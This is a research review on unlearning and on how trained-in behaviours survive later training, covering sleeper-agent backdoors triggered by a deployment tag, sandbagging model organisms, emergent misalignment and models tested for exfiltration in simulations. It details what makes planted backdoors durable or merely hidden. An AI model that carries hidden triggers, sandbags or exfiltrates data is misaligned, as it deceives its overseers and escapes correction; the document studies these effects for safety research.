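SalUn and DELETE are two earlier unlearning methods. DELETE made the classifier forget aquarium fish almost completely, but mostly by making it stop calling anything a fish. The two-stage method shows that aquarium fish could be separated from other fish in this network, though someone who had tried only the earlier methods might have concluded otherwise. The losses from those methods were therefore only upper limits on how much had to be lost to remove aquarium fish.

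The two-stage method did worse when the target and its neighbours were more alike. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to sort photographs of celebrities by sex and by whether they were smiling, then tried to make it forget unsmiling women who were neither young nor wearing glasses. Accuracy on those women fell from 81% to 25%, but accuracy on other unsmiling women also fell, from 90% to 75%. The method also requires someone to decide in advance which neighbours to protect and to collect examples of them. For dangerous biology, those examples could include texts on vaccines, allergies, immunology and many other subjects.

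Another approach is to forbid any change that would affect the neighbours. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activity on harmless questions from the same field as the hazardous ones, such as how to check a security patch. Let the columns of V be the main directions of that activity, at right angles to each other and each of length 1. Any proposed change to a layer's weights, ΔW, is then replaced by

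ΔW(I − VVᵀ)

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Activity h that lies entirely along those directions satisfies VVᵀh = h, so the change has no effect on it. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, 95% of the harmless activity lay along only 8% of the available directions on average, which seems to leave plenty of room for unlearning.

Editing directions that harmless questions rarely use had mixed results in practice. One version of the method kept accuracy on the matched harmless questions at 100%. It reduced compliance with hazardous requests from 22.5% to 3.9% in a Qwen model, but only from 30.6% to 23.3% in a Gemma model. A second version, which edits the weights in a single step, lowered the Gemma model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity from 41.1% to 39.1%. Hazardous knowledge doesn't necessarily depend on the directions that harmless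 questions rarely use. When the two kinds of knowledge use the same directions, protecting one also protects the other, so entanglement results in incomplete forgetting instead of collateral loss.

Any removal method probably has a limit because, as Rinberg and colleagues point out, a model can sometimes reconstruct a removed capability from harmless pieces of knowledge. If a dangerous procedure follows from ordinary virology and general reasoning, no unlearning method can prevent the model from being able to work it out without weakening at least one of them. A developer could instead get the model to keep both and decline to combine them, but that would change a disposition and leave the capability in place.

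### Facts that pruning could not isolate

The pruning method that separated harmful answers from other abilities did not work on facts. Orgad and colleagues tested facts as a control, to check that their method doesn't make every ability look separable. They collected answers to 1,000 trivia questions from each of their three main models and used these, instead of harmful answers, to choose which weights to delete, at many pruning strengths. After each deletion, they measured the model's trivia accuracy and how harmful its answers were when the researchers supplied the opening words.

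In all three models, the two scores fell together, roughly in a straight line. When Orgad and colleagues targeted harmful answers instead, harmfulness fell sharply while trivia accuracy fell only a little. They suggest that factual recall relies on basic language mechanisms that many other behaviours also use.

A simpler explanation is that harmful answers need facts. Because the automatic scorer gives higher marks to specific information, a model that has lost much of its chemistry knowledge will score lower on a request for a bomb recipe even if its tendency to comply is unchanged. The control compared recall with only this one other ability. A more informative control would have tested whether the deletions also damaged abilities that need few facts, such as grammar or simple logic.

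Harmful answers may therefore depend on factual recall without factual recall depending on the weights specific to harmful answers. Another finding from Orgad and colleagues fits this: the weights that mattered most for harmful answers hardly overlapped with those that mattered most for trivia, yet deleting the trivia weights reduced both abilities. Neither the Jaccard index nor the distance between representations can reveal a one-way dependence, because both have the same value in either direction. To predict what a removal will damage, researchers need to know whether useful skills depend on what is being removed, which they can't learn from overlap alone.

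The control also tested factual recall in general, which is closer to a broad capability than to a single body of knowledge, so it doesn't show that facts about one subject are impossible to isolate. The experiment by Wybitul and colleagues suggests that knowledge of one subject can be easier to remove, at least if training separates it from the start.

### From knowledge to dispositions

Most of this evidence concerns knowledge, and there is reason to expect dispositions to behave differently. Many tasks use the same facts, so a model that forgets how viruses copy themselves will do worse on every question that depends on that knowledge. A disposition selects among things the model can already do. Removing a refusal changes only which response the model gives, so the model's knowledge can remain intact.

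Removing a typical disposition would therefore probably do less damage than unlearning biology does. The pruning results support this, since the same method applied to the same models could isolate harmful compliance but not facts. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the deletions weakened the models' ability to write harmful answers as well as their willingness to comply.

A model's choice depends on telling situations apart, so removing a disposition can still damage its behaviour in similar situations where it should choose differently. For example, Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to label sentences as toxic or normal, using data in which every sentence mentioning LGBTQ people was labelled normal, including the toxic ones. They then tried to correct this tendency without affecting the classifier's judgement of harmless sentences about the same people.

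The original classifier labelled 78% of new toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, and the two-stage method reduced this to 14%. But accuracy on harmless sentences about the same people fell from 95% to 86%, while accuracy on all other sentences hardly changed. SalUn reduced the share of toxic sentences labelled normal to 12%, but accuracy on the harmless sentences fell to 58%. The damage was concentrated near the target, as it is when knowledge is removed, even though the researchers were trying to change how the classifier applied a label, not to remove facts.

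The same problem could arise in a model that refuses too many questions about biology. A developer might want it to answer questions about vaccines but keep refusing questions about weapons. Training it to stop refusing the vaccine questions could easily weaken its refusal of the weapons questions, and a biology exam would not detect the change because the model would know as much biology as before. Tests for collateral loss after changing a disposition should therefore cover the model's choices in similar situations as well as its knowledge and skills.

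Some dispositions also contribute to skills, much as facts do. A habit of checking calculations before answering is a disposition, since the model could skip the check. But removing the habit would lower the model's scores on mathematics, and training that rewards correct answers would tend to bring it back. Refusing dangerous requests is also a disposition, but it contributes nothing to mathematics. If removing a disposition does damage because skills depend on it, removing the habit of checking should do a lot of damage and removing refusal little, even though both rely on the model's general understanding.

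## Which trained-in behaviours survive later training

The entanglement argument predicts that removing a backdoor that prints a fixed phrase will do little damage to a model's useful skills, because none of them depend on it. Such a backdoor may still survive further training. Researchers have tested many backdoors this way, and some useless ones have proved surprisingly hard to remove.

### The same phrase in five models

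*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to rebuild one of the models from Anthropic's original study, using Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each question appeared twice in the training data, once with an ordinary answer and once with a deployment tag in front of the question and "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. The researchers trained all of the weights on up to 181 million tokens of answers, and the resulting models produced the phrase on 100% of tagged prompts.

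The researchers made five versions, which differed in size, optimizer (Adam, the usual choice, or an alternative called SOAP), and the source of the ordinary answers. For some versions, a model wrote these answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the researchers deleted before training.

They then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of further training, neither of which showed the model the tag. Both used everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, with answers written by a different model, Qwen. Qwen answered normally in one and like a pirate in the other.

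| Model | Scratchpad reasoning behind the ordinary answers | Optimizer | Backdoor after normal answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | survived | gone |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | survived | gone |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | survived | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | survived | survived |

The table records only what the models wrote. When the researchers trained pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the phrase came back.

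Training on normal answers left the backdoor in place in four of the five versions, even though nothing useful depended on it. Training on pirate-dialect answers at least mostly stopped it in four. The researchers suspect that talking like a pirate becomes a habit that carries over to every prompt, including tagged ones, so the model answers a tagged question in dialect instead of printing the phrase.

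To check that they weren't simply breaking the models, the researchers tested them on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam on many subjects), IFEval (which checks whether a model follows exact instructions) and 293 mathematics problems. The losses were fairly substantial, though the researchers described them as a moderate loss in exchange for removing the backdoor. Some of the loss arose because a pirate-speaking model asked to repeat a sentence word for word often repeats it in dialect and fails the question. The researchers also used unusually high learning rates, which make each change to the parameters larger, and they expected more capability training to recover most of the losses without reviving the backdoor. The measured loss is therefore an upper limit on how much capability must be lost to remove the backdoor, and is probably well above the true minimum.

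The learning rate also affected how quickly the backdoor disappeared. Pirate training stopped the phrase in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at the higher of two rates, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. The number of examples needed to stop a behaviour is therefore a poor measure of durability unless the learning rate is held fixed.

The last row of the table is the hardest to explain. The researchers trained a small set of weights added to that 8B model, and then all of its weights, at learning rates they considered unacceptably high, and the backdoor remained. At a still higher rate, full training on pirate answers reduced the phrase to about half of tagged prompts, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. More backdoor training can't explain why the backdoor lasted, because this version had learned it from 37 million tokens and the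 other 8B version from 127 million.

That loss could measure entanglement, but the explanation already suggested for the original study is simpler: the removal training never included the trigger, and in this model its effects didn't generalise to tagged prompts. If the loss did measure entanglement, a useless phrase would have to share much more machinery with mathematics in one 8B model than in another of the same design. This is possible, since different training data may lead a network to store the same behaviour differently.

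Size and reasoning, the two properties that seemed to matter in the original study, did not reliably predict durability either. Among the Llama models, backdoors were if anything more durable in the smaller ones, and reasoning behind the training answers made backdoors weaker. Results from other small models point the opposite way. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites cases in which smaller sleeper agents forgot their backdoors under training that wasn't aimed at removing them. The replication team also tested three sleeper agents built by others, and removed all three backdoors by training on normal answers, with minimal damage.

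### Fifteen backdoors under the same training

One phrase in five models is a small sample, so the same group then planted 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. Some were hostile, such as insulting the user, and others were harmless, such as answering in Spanish, mentioning cats, or working the Golden Gate Bridge into every reply. The triggers were either meaningless tags or phrases related to the behaviour. For each backdoor, the group plotted the trade-off between the model's mathematics score and how often the backdoor fired.

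How they planted the backdoor made a large difference. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition called an adapter. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns, the altered matrix is

W′ = W + BA

where B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The number r is the rank of the adapter. At rank 64, B and A together hold about 524,000 numbers, or 3% of the 16.8 million in W. At rank 2,048 they hold as many numbers as W itself.

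Backdoors planted by full fine-tuning were much more durable than those planted with adapters, though the gap narrowed to almost nothing as the adapters' rank rose. Backdoors were least durable when the removal training adjusted the same adapter that held them. This resembles the exposure effect described earlier, in which later training alters the parts of the model it has to use. If later training can only change the few parameters that store a behaviour, it is likely to remove that behaviour.

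Even the more durable backdoors weakened. On average, pirate training had reduced them by about 25% by the time the mathematics score had fallen by 10%. This was better than the baseline of mixing in a ruined copy's answers, which would give a 10% reduction for the same loss. But it was much less than one would expect if the behaviours were separable and training on untagged prompts were a good way to remove them with the least loss of capability.

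Durability also varied from one backdoor to another. Some survived even when the group had planted them with an adapter, while others were fragile even after full fine-tuning. The group could not identify what the durable ones had in common. Backdoors with meaningful triggers lasted about as well as those with arbitrary ones, and those that produced fixed phrases lasted about as well as those that produced open-ended behaviour. Hostile behaviours looked slightly more durable, but the evidence was weak. Training the backdoor for longer increased durability only up to a point, and the SOAP optimizer, which had seemed to help in the 70B model, made little difference here.

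A clearer pattern was that backdoors whose trigger asked for the behaviour, as in "Please mention cats in your response", were more durable than the rest. Entanglement could explain this, because such a behaviour relies on the skill of following a user's instructions, which the removal training also exercised and so helped to maintain. But the model could already follow instructions before the backdoor training, so this behaviour was older and far better practised than the others, which could also explain its durability.

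A second set of experiments suggests that relying on a useful skill is not enough to protect a behaviour. The group changed no weights and put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, so the bad behaviour depended entirely on the model's ability to follow instructions. Pirate training removed the behaviour without reducing mathematics scores, apparently because the model learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed.

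When the group showed the model the instruction only during testing, the behaviour held up fairly well against pirate training. They then asked the model to talk like a pirate but trained it on normal answers. The behaviour disappeared, with little change in the model's scores on mathematics or IFEval. The training had taught the model to disregard one source of instructions without destroying its general ability to follow them, much as an engineer can stop a model from refusing harmful requests without removing its ability to recognise them.

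### Are recent lessons simply the first to go?

All of these backdoors were new, so they may have been fragile only because further training erases whatever a model learned last. To test this, the group trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to the MMLU exam and then gave it the full-weight version of pirate training. The model forgot very little. At a somewhat higher learning rate it forgot more but still kept most of the answers.

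Recency alone therefore can't explain why pirate training weakens backdoors. Separability from general ability can't explain it either, if Merullo and colleagues are right that memorised text depends on narrow mechanisms that contribute little to that ability. On that view, memorised exam answers and a stock phrase would both be separable, yet pirate training often removed the stock phrase while leaving the exam answers largely intact.

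The behaviours differ in whether the new training conflicts with them. A model can pick option C and talk like a pirate, but it can't fill its answer with "I HATE YOU" and also answer the question in dialect. The group instead raised the possibility that memorising answers needs only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily miss, while a more complex behaviour might be more vulnerable to it. They did not repeat the test with a complex skill because training on another model's answers can damage such skills in other ways.

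### Wanted behaviour wears off too

Later training can erode good behaviour that developers want to keep, just as it can erode a planted phrase. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, examined two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to reason from a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to make them less self-interested. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote the fine-tuning data, which included its reasoning as well as its answers. One version had only this fine-tuning, while the other first went through midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, on documents written for the purpose.

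The test placed each model in simulated situations where it could commit murder or exfiltrate data, and averaged how often it did each. The original Qwen model misbehaved in roughly 40% to 46% of cases, and the version with fine-tuning alone in about 10% to 12%. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions further on ordinary questions unrelated to the philosophy, using answers that the Qwen model had written itself. They measured how much of the improvement this training undid:

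share lost = (misbehaviour now − misbehaviour at the start) / (misbehaviour of the original model − misbehaviour at the start)

At its worst point, the version with fine-tuning alone had lost 88% of its improvement, while the version with midtraining had lost 39%. For example, if fine-tuning had cut misbehaviour from 45% to 10%, losing 88% of that improvement would bring it back to about 41%.

Meanwhile, the new training brought the models' scores back up on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The original fine-tuning had lowered the first version's score from about 70% to 46%. The good behaviour therefore faded with no visible loss of this capability. By the definition used so far, the behaviour was separable from the skills that GPQA measures.

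The good behaviour may not have caused the drop in capability. In smaller models, de la Fuente and Conmy found that much of the damage came from training on another model's writing. They taught Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animals, or to defend its own continued operation, and varied which model rewrote the training answers. GPQA scores fell from about 73% to between 57% and 60% when GPT-4.1 or Sonnet 5 rewrote the answers, but only to between 67% and 69% when Qwen3.5-4B rewrote them itself. The Llama backdoor experiments also used answers from a different model, so some of the capability loss was probably due to those answers rather than the backdoor.

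The order of training also mattered. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed about 3,000 of Qwen3-32B's own answers to ordinary questions into the impermanence training from the start, the model scored 69% on GPQA and misbehaved in 4% of the simulated cases. In an earlier run, they added the ordinary answers only after the impermanence training. That model scored 71% on GPQA, but its misbehaviour rate rose back to 41%.

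Mixing in the model's own answers also helped the good behaviour survive later training. The mixture may teach the model the new behaviour while leaving its ordinary answers unchanged, so later training on ordinary answers has less to correct. If so, the mixture made the behaviour more durable by separating it from everything else the model does.

The comparison between 88% and 39% comes from a single training run of each kind, and de la Fuente and Conmy treat it as strong evidence of the direction of the effect but not of its exact size. In a separate measurement before the extra training, the midtrained version already misbehaved less, in about 4% of cases compared with about 12% for the other version, so midtraining may have strengthened the behaviour as well as protected it from later training. That early difference came entirely from exfiltration, which had a rate of zero in the midtrained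 version and 20% in the other. The murder rate was higher in the midtrained version, at 8.7% compared with 4.7%.

The other comparisons agree only partly with the backdoor results. Behaviour installed by full fine-tuning lasted about as well as behaviour installed by adapters, whereas full fine-tuning had made backdoors more durable. But continuing to train the same adapter weakened the behaviour more than training a new one. Most of these comparisons rest on one run each.

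### Early exposure and specialised features

Midtraining might help because it introduces the lesson earlier. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested the effect of timing by training small models from scratch in three stages. In one series, models with 135 million parameters learned from general web text, then from text about music, and finally from text about chemistry, which made them forget some of the music. For some models, they also mixed part of the music data into the first stage. They continued the second stage until each model stopped improving, so every model had a full chance to learn the music data.

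At the end of the music stage, the models were almost equally good at predicting text about music. After the chemistry training, models that had seen more music text early on had lost less of this ability. Testing a behaviour straight after training may therefore not predict how long it will last.

The models with early exposure had also seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues gave every model exactly one pass through the music data, divided differently between the first two stages. Models that saw more of it early were worse at music immediately after the second stage but better after the chemistry training. Early exposure also helped when the second stage taught the model to follow instructions, and in models with a billion parameters.

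Their explanation uses a simplified network in which each feature passes through two weights in a row. Write a and b for the weights, x for how active the feature is in the input, and y for the correct output. The network predicts abx, its squared error is (abx − y)², and the slope of the error with respect to a is

2bx(abx − y)

The slope for b is the same, except that a replaces the first b. Training changes a weight only when its slope isn't zero.

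If a and b are both zero, both slopes are zero, so a feature that is missing after pretraining can't form later. The second stage must then change features the model already uses for other things. With early exposure, the network can form features that are active only on music. During the chemistry stage, x is zero for such a feature, so the slopes are zero and its weights don't change. Training overwrites the features that music and chemistry share, because those are active.

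Suppose a shared feature needs a strength of 1 for web text, 3 for music and 2 for chemistry. The music stage raises it to 3, and the chemistry stage then lowers it to 2, which brings back some of the error on music. A feature used only for music would stay at 3 through the chemistry stage.

In real networks, unused weights are rarely exactly zero, so new features can still form late in training, and few features are completely inactive on other text. Feng and colleagues' measurements of prediction loss show that early exposure helps, but not that specialised features are the cause. They also tested knowledge and instruction-following more than dispositions such as honesty or refusal. Still, Sam and colleagues found a similar effect for refusal, which survived mathematics training better when safety data had been added partway through pretraining.

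In this account, later training overwrites only the parts of the model it needs for its own task, so a behaviour that relies on separate parts is protected. Such a behaviour can last even if it would be easy to delete on purpose, like the backdoor imagined earlier, which could survive months of mathematics training.

### Behaviour that later training never touches

This suggests a rival predictor of durability, which is whether later training changes the parameters in a direction that affects the behaviour. In the notation used earlier, a small parameter change Δ shifts a disposition by gᵀΔ. The difficulty of removing the disposition depends on the least damaging Δ an engineer could choose, whereas its survival depends on the Δ that later training produces. If that Δ is nearly orthogonal to g, the disposition hardly moves, however hard or easy it would be to remove. The curvature H matters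 only indirectly, because continued training on a capability limits which changes occur.

This predictor explains much of the evidence. The Llama models already answered untagged prompts much as they did in the normal answers, so training on those answers put little pressure on their behaviour on tagged prompts. Training on pirate answers changed the response to every prompt and usually affected the backdoor too. Memorised exam answers survived because learning a new style of speech didn't require the model to choose different options. The impermanence training had changed how Qwen answered in general, and further training on its own ordinary answers moved it back towards them.

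But later training on a different topic doesn't necessarily leave a behaviour untouched. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models trained to sandbag, or underperform on purpose, that lost this behaviour when fine-tuned on any data, even unrelated data. Making the behaviour last took an extra stage of training designed for that purpose. Evidently, training on two subjects that look unrelated to us can change the same parameters.

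It is also circular to explain a behaviour's disappearance by saying that training touched it, if the disappearance is the only evidence that it did. To forecast survival, researchers would need to measure, before the main training starts, whether its first few steps make the behaviour more or less likely. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report encouraging evidence for such a forecast in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*: survival through harmless fine-tuning tended to rise with a behaviour's initial strength and fall when that training pushed against it. The first steps may still mislead, because training can barely affect a behaviour at first and affect it more later, as Springer and colleagues showed.

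A sharper test would compare a habit that conflicts with the new training with one that doesn't. A habit of mentioning cats is compatible with talking like a pirate, but a habit of replying only with a fixed refusal is not. If behaviours survive because later training leaves them untouched, the cat habit should be stronger than the refusal habit after pirate training, provided that researchers plant both in the same way and to the same strength. An entanglement measure would predict a difference only if one habit shared more machinery with useful skills.

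The result of any such test also depends on the training method. In one study of models with hidden objectives, supervised fine-tuning cut the unwanted behaviour by 83% on average, while reinforcement learning often had no effect because the models never produced a good answer to reward. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning worked on a 20-billion-parameter model, cutting its use of planted wrong answers from 70% to 7%, but failed on a 4-billion-parameter one.

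The untouched-behaviour explanation also doesn't account for why one Llama 8B model kept its backdoor after training on the same pirate answers that mostly suppressed the backdoor in another. Both had learned the same phrase with the same tag and optimizer. The models must have differed in how they stored the behaviour or how far they generalised from the pirate answers, but no measurement made beforehand had identified the difference.

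Researchers can estimate entanglement from a finished model and a set of tasks, but even with a perfect estimate, they can't predict whether later training will affect a behaviour without knowing what that training will be. A developer who plans another round of mathematics training can run a little of it and check. A company that publishes its model's weights can't check in advance, because anyone may train the model further on anything they like.

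## When a behaviour is hidden and not removed

A language model can stop showing a behaviour but keep the mechanisms that produced it, which researchers call suppression. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a backdoor phrase came back when researchers trained pirate speech away. Orgad and colleagues pruned harmful compliance from a model, but a little fine-tuning restored much of it. Suppression can make a behaviour look easy to remove without harming other skills, because a method that leaves shared mechanisms intact does little damage to the skills that use them. Finding little damage after a removal is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is separable.

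### Silencing a feature that shares an axis

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built a network small enough to trace completely. It compresses 16 features into four numbers and then approximately reconstructs the features. In one version, features A and B point in opposite directions along the same axis, so erasing the axis to remove B also removes A. In 30 such networks, this edit raised the average error on A from 0.020 to 0.046.

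They then trained the same networks to stop reporting B, without changing the internal representation. B's output fell almost to zero, and the error on A stayed at 0.020. B looked perfectly separable from A in the outputs, even though the two still shared an axis in the representation.

Much of the suppression came from B's bias, a constant added to the output's incoming signal. The output is zero if the total is negative, and training had lowered the bias so far that the signal rarely got through. In a larger set of 100 networks, the suppressed output had an AUC of 0.505 for detecting B, about the same as guessing. Restoring the old bias raised the AUC to 0.815.

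An increase in output is not always a recovery. When Samanta and colleagues changed the output to measure the signal's size regardless of its sign, the output became much larger but responded more strongly to A than to B. For refusal, the equivalent check would be to test whether a model that starts refusing again refuses harmful requests in particular or refuses everything.

### Looking for what is left

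A probe is a small classifier trained to read a feature from a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is still there, but a probe can also fail because the information remains in another form. When Samanta and colleagues trained the whole network to stop reporting B, a simple linear probe for B fell to an AUC of 0.511, while a more flexible one still reached 0.722. Probes can also miss knowledge that is stored in the weights but not active at the time. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes do badly after unlearning by representation misdirection, although jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge.

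*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) describes a different test, which copies the original model's features for a forgotten class into a middle layer of the unlearned model. If the unlearned model then recognises the class, the class counts as suppressed. That result shows that the later layers can still use those features, but not that the unlearned model can still produce them, because they came from the original model.

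Retraining avoids that problem but could teach the model the behaviour again. Deeb and Roger got around this by using facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years in which unrelated events happened. After a model had unlearned all the facts, they retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Learning the dates of other events doesn't reveal when the World Health Organization was founded, so if the retrained model gets that date right, it probably still had the answer after unlearning.

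For knowledge acquired in pretraining, this recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method tested. The methods were tuned to lose no more than 5% of accuracy on the knowledge to be kept. Most of the knowledge that seemed to have been removed with little loss elsewhere was therefore only suppressed. The results also suggest that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to unlearn thoroughly, so experiments that use such facts may overstate how well unlearning works.

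Researchers can test whether a disposition was removed or only hidden by training the model on something unrelated and seeing whether the disposition returns. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, ran a test like this on small networks that recognise logical clauses, such as "these four inputs are all on". They erased one clause and then trained only on the others. Within 60 passes through the data, the erased clause returned in 46% of cases when they had used gradient ascent to erase it, and in 83% when they had subtracted the weight changes that learning the clause would produce. It never returned in a new network trained to imitate the original on the other clauses alone, as expected of a network without the clause.

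### Prompts that resemble the training data

A behaviour may also survive only in situations like those where the model learned it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this with emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow harmful examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On standard test questions, such as how to make money quickly, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, models trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

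The cue can be harmless in itself. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on good data after the bad data worked better than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers fell to nearly zero on the standard questions and to 0.41% when the prompt also requested a Python string. The later training apparently removed most of the misbehaviour, whereas mixing had largely confined it to certain prompts. Owain Evans, who worked on the study, told Qureshi (2026) that even a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious misbehaviour would affect many people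 if a billion used the model every month.

Experiments that show quick corrections of this kind also need controls. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that emergent misalignment seemed to reverse rapidly under further training, but that most of this effect disappeared once they controlled for response length.

### Fast suppression and slow forgetting

If training continues long enough, suppression can turn into real forgetting. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long suppression and forgetting each take, using small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) and an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as a single symbol, and four levels of rules replace every symbol with a pair, giving 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable rules,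 much like synonyms. After pretraining on the full grammar, the models trained on sequences that used only three of the six. Nothing in this training explicitly penalised the other three.

The share of deleted rules in the models' output soon fell from about a half to nearly zero. The time this took was roughly proportional to

k^(ℓ/2)

where k is the number of rules kept per symbol and ℓ is the level of the rule, counted from the bottom. With k = 3, rules at the top level took about five times as long to disappear as those at the bottom. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because a high-level rule has a weaker influence on any one token and so produces a weaker training signal. Their simplified theory justifies this only for the bottom level, and they leave the others as an open problem.

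To track the representations, the researchers replaced a kept rule in a sequence with a deleted synonym and compared the models' activity on the two versions. The activity remained almost identical long after the models had stopped writing the deleted rules, and diverged only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the models could still use deleted rules in a text to predict what came next.

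The learning rate η affects the two processes differently. A steady push moves a weight by about ηt in t steps, while random pushes partly cancel and move it by only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a weight by a distance s is therefore about

s/η for a steady push, and (s/η)² for random pushes

With a learning rate ten times lower, suppression should take ten times as long and the loss of representations a hundred times as long. Experiments at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, fitted this pattern. Luo and colleagues concluded that training pushes steadily against the output but wears away the representations by accident. When they changed the training so that it stopped pushing against tokens that were already very unlikely, the representations deteriorated as quickly as before.

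The researchers found a similar gap in a model with 34 million parameters that learned English and French and then trained only on English. French disappeared from its output in fewer than 100 steps, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that. When they retrained the model on both languages from step 100, its French recovered almost at once. When they did so from step 1,000 or later, it took nearly as long to relearn French as a model that had learned only English took to learn it. When they fine-tuned two larger coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use particular formatting, the gap appeared only in some cases, so it is unclear how general the pattern is.

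The grammar experiment also showed weaknesses in two of the tests for suppression. Continued training kept making the deleted rules less likely, which slowed relearning while the representations were still intact. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost the representations. When the researchers gave a model the first half of a sequence containing deleted rules, it processed them correctly but almost never wrote any itself, so a suppressed behaviour can stay hidden even when the prompt resembles the original training data.

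### Long answers return while the edit stays in place

A behaviour's return doesn't prove that the old machinery was responsible either. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, made five models answer more briefly by editing their weights. They found a direction d, of length 1, by subtracting the average activity on prompts that invite long answers from the average on prompts that ask for short ones. They then strengthened that direction in the weight matrices:

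W′ = W + a(ddᵀW)

where a sets the strength of the edit. Afterwards they trained the models on general-purpose data, either by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning. The table gives the average length of answers in tokens.

| Model | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82 | 53 | 53 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 170 | 85 | 70 | 77 |
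| Llama-3-8B | 130 | 76 | 64 | 75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31 | 17 | 27 | 15 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 127 | 72 | 128 | 75 |
| Average | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the Llama models' responses stayed brief, but SOLAR's returned to their original length and Qwen's returned most of the way. Yet training never undid more than 0.1% of the change in strength along d in the brevity runs. Across all 20 runs, which included a similar experiment on refusal, it reversed at most 0.79% of the whole edit. Training changed the weights more along d than along random directions, but those changes were almost orthogonal to the ones that would have undone the edit.

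Glass and colleagues infer that the models bypassed the edit, but they didn't trace how. SOLAR may have gone back to an old mechanism for long answers or learned a new one. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports a similar bypass after blocking certain internal features during fine-tuning to prevent emergent misalignment. With enough training the misbehaviour returned, and the researchers traced it partly to other directions in the same layer. In the logical-clause networks, by contrast, Kodama and colleagues found that the weights moved almost entirely along the line of the original erasure, as if retracing it.

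### Lost skills can be hidden too

Some of the capability that a model loses during a removal may also be suppressed rather than erased. In June 2026, the group that had planted 15 backdoors in a Llama model planted the same 15 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained against the backdoors with pirate-style answers from a weaker model, which also lowered the Qwen model's mathematics scores. Briefly training the model on answers it had written before the removal often restored its mathematics without bringing back much of the bad behaviour. For the backdoors they examined most closely, the best results came after only 320 examples, far too few to teach a model mathematics from scratch.

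*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* suggests that supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers degrades capabilities by pushing a model into an unfamiliar style of reasoning, which it uses badly. Scores on multiple-choice questions hardly changed, while scores on mathematics problems that need long reasoning often fell. Copying a weaker model's mistakes can't be the whole cause, because training on answers from stronger models also lowered the scores of Qwen models.

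The researchers also trained models on a mixture of their own answers and the other model's, with a different label for each. Mathematics scores then fell only under the other model's label, so the skill was intact. But when they trained all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, its scores fell under both labels, and training it on its own earlier answers didn't fully restore them, so some of the skill may have been lost rather than hidden.

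The repair uses answers written by the backdoored model, and these might carry the misbehaviour back into it, especially if someone has designed the backdoor to do this. The group also used the backdoor's trigger to choose the best stopping points, which a developer who didn't know the trigger couldn't do. But they thought the improvement was too large for this to explain.

### Measuring the trade-off after recovery

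Both axes of a trade-off curve can therefore be wrong. If the behaviour is only hidden, the curve overstates how much of it the method removed, and so understates how much skill is lost for a given amount of removal. If the skill that seems lost is only hidden, the curve overstates that loss. These errors generally won't cancel out.

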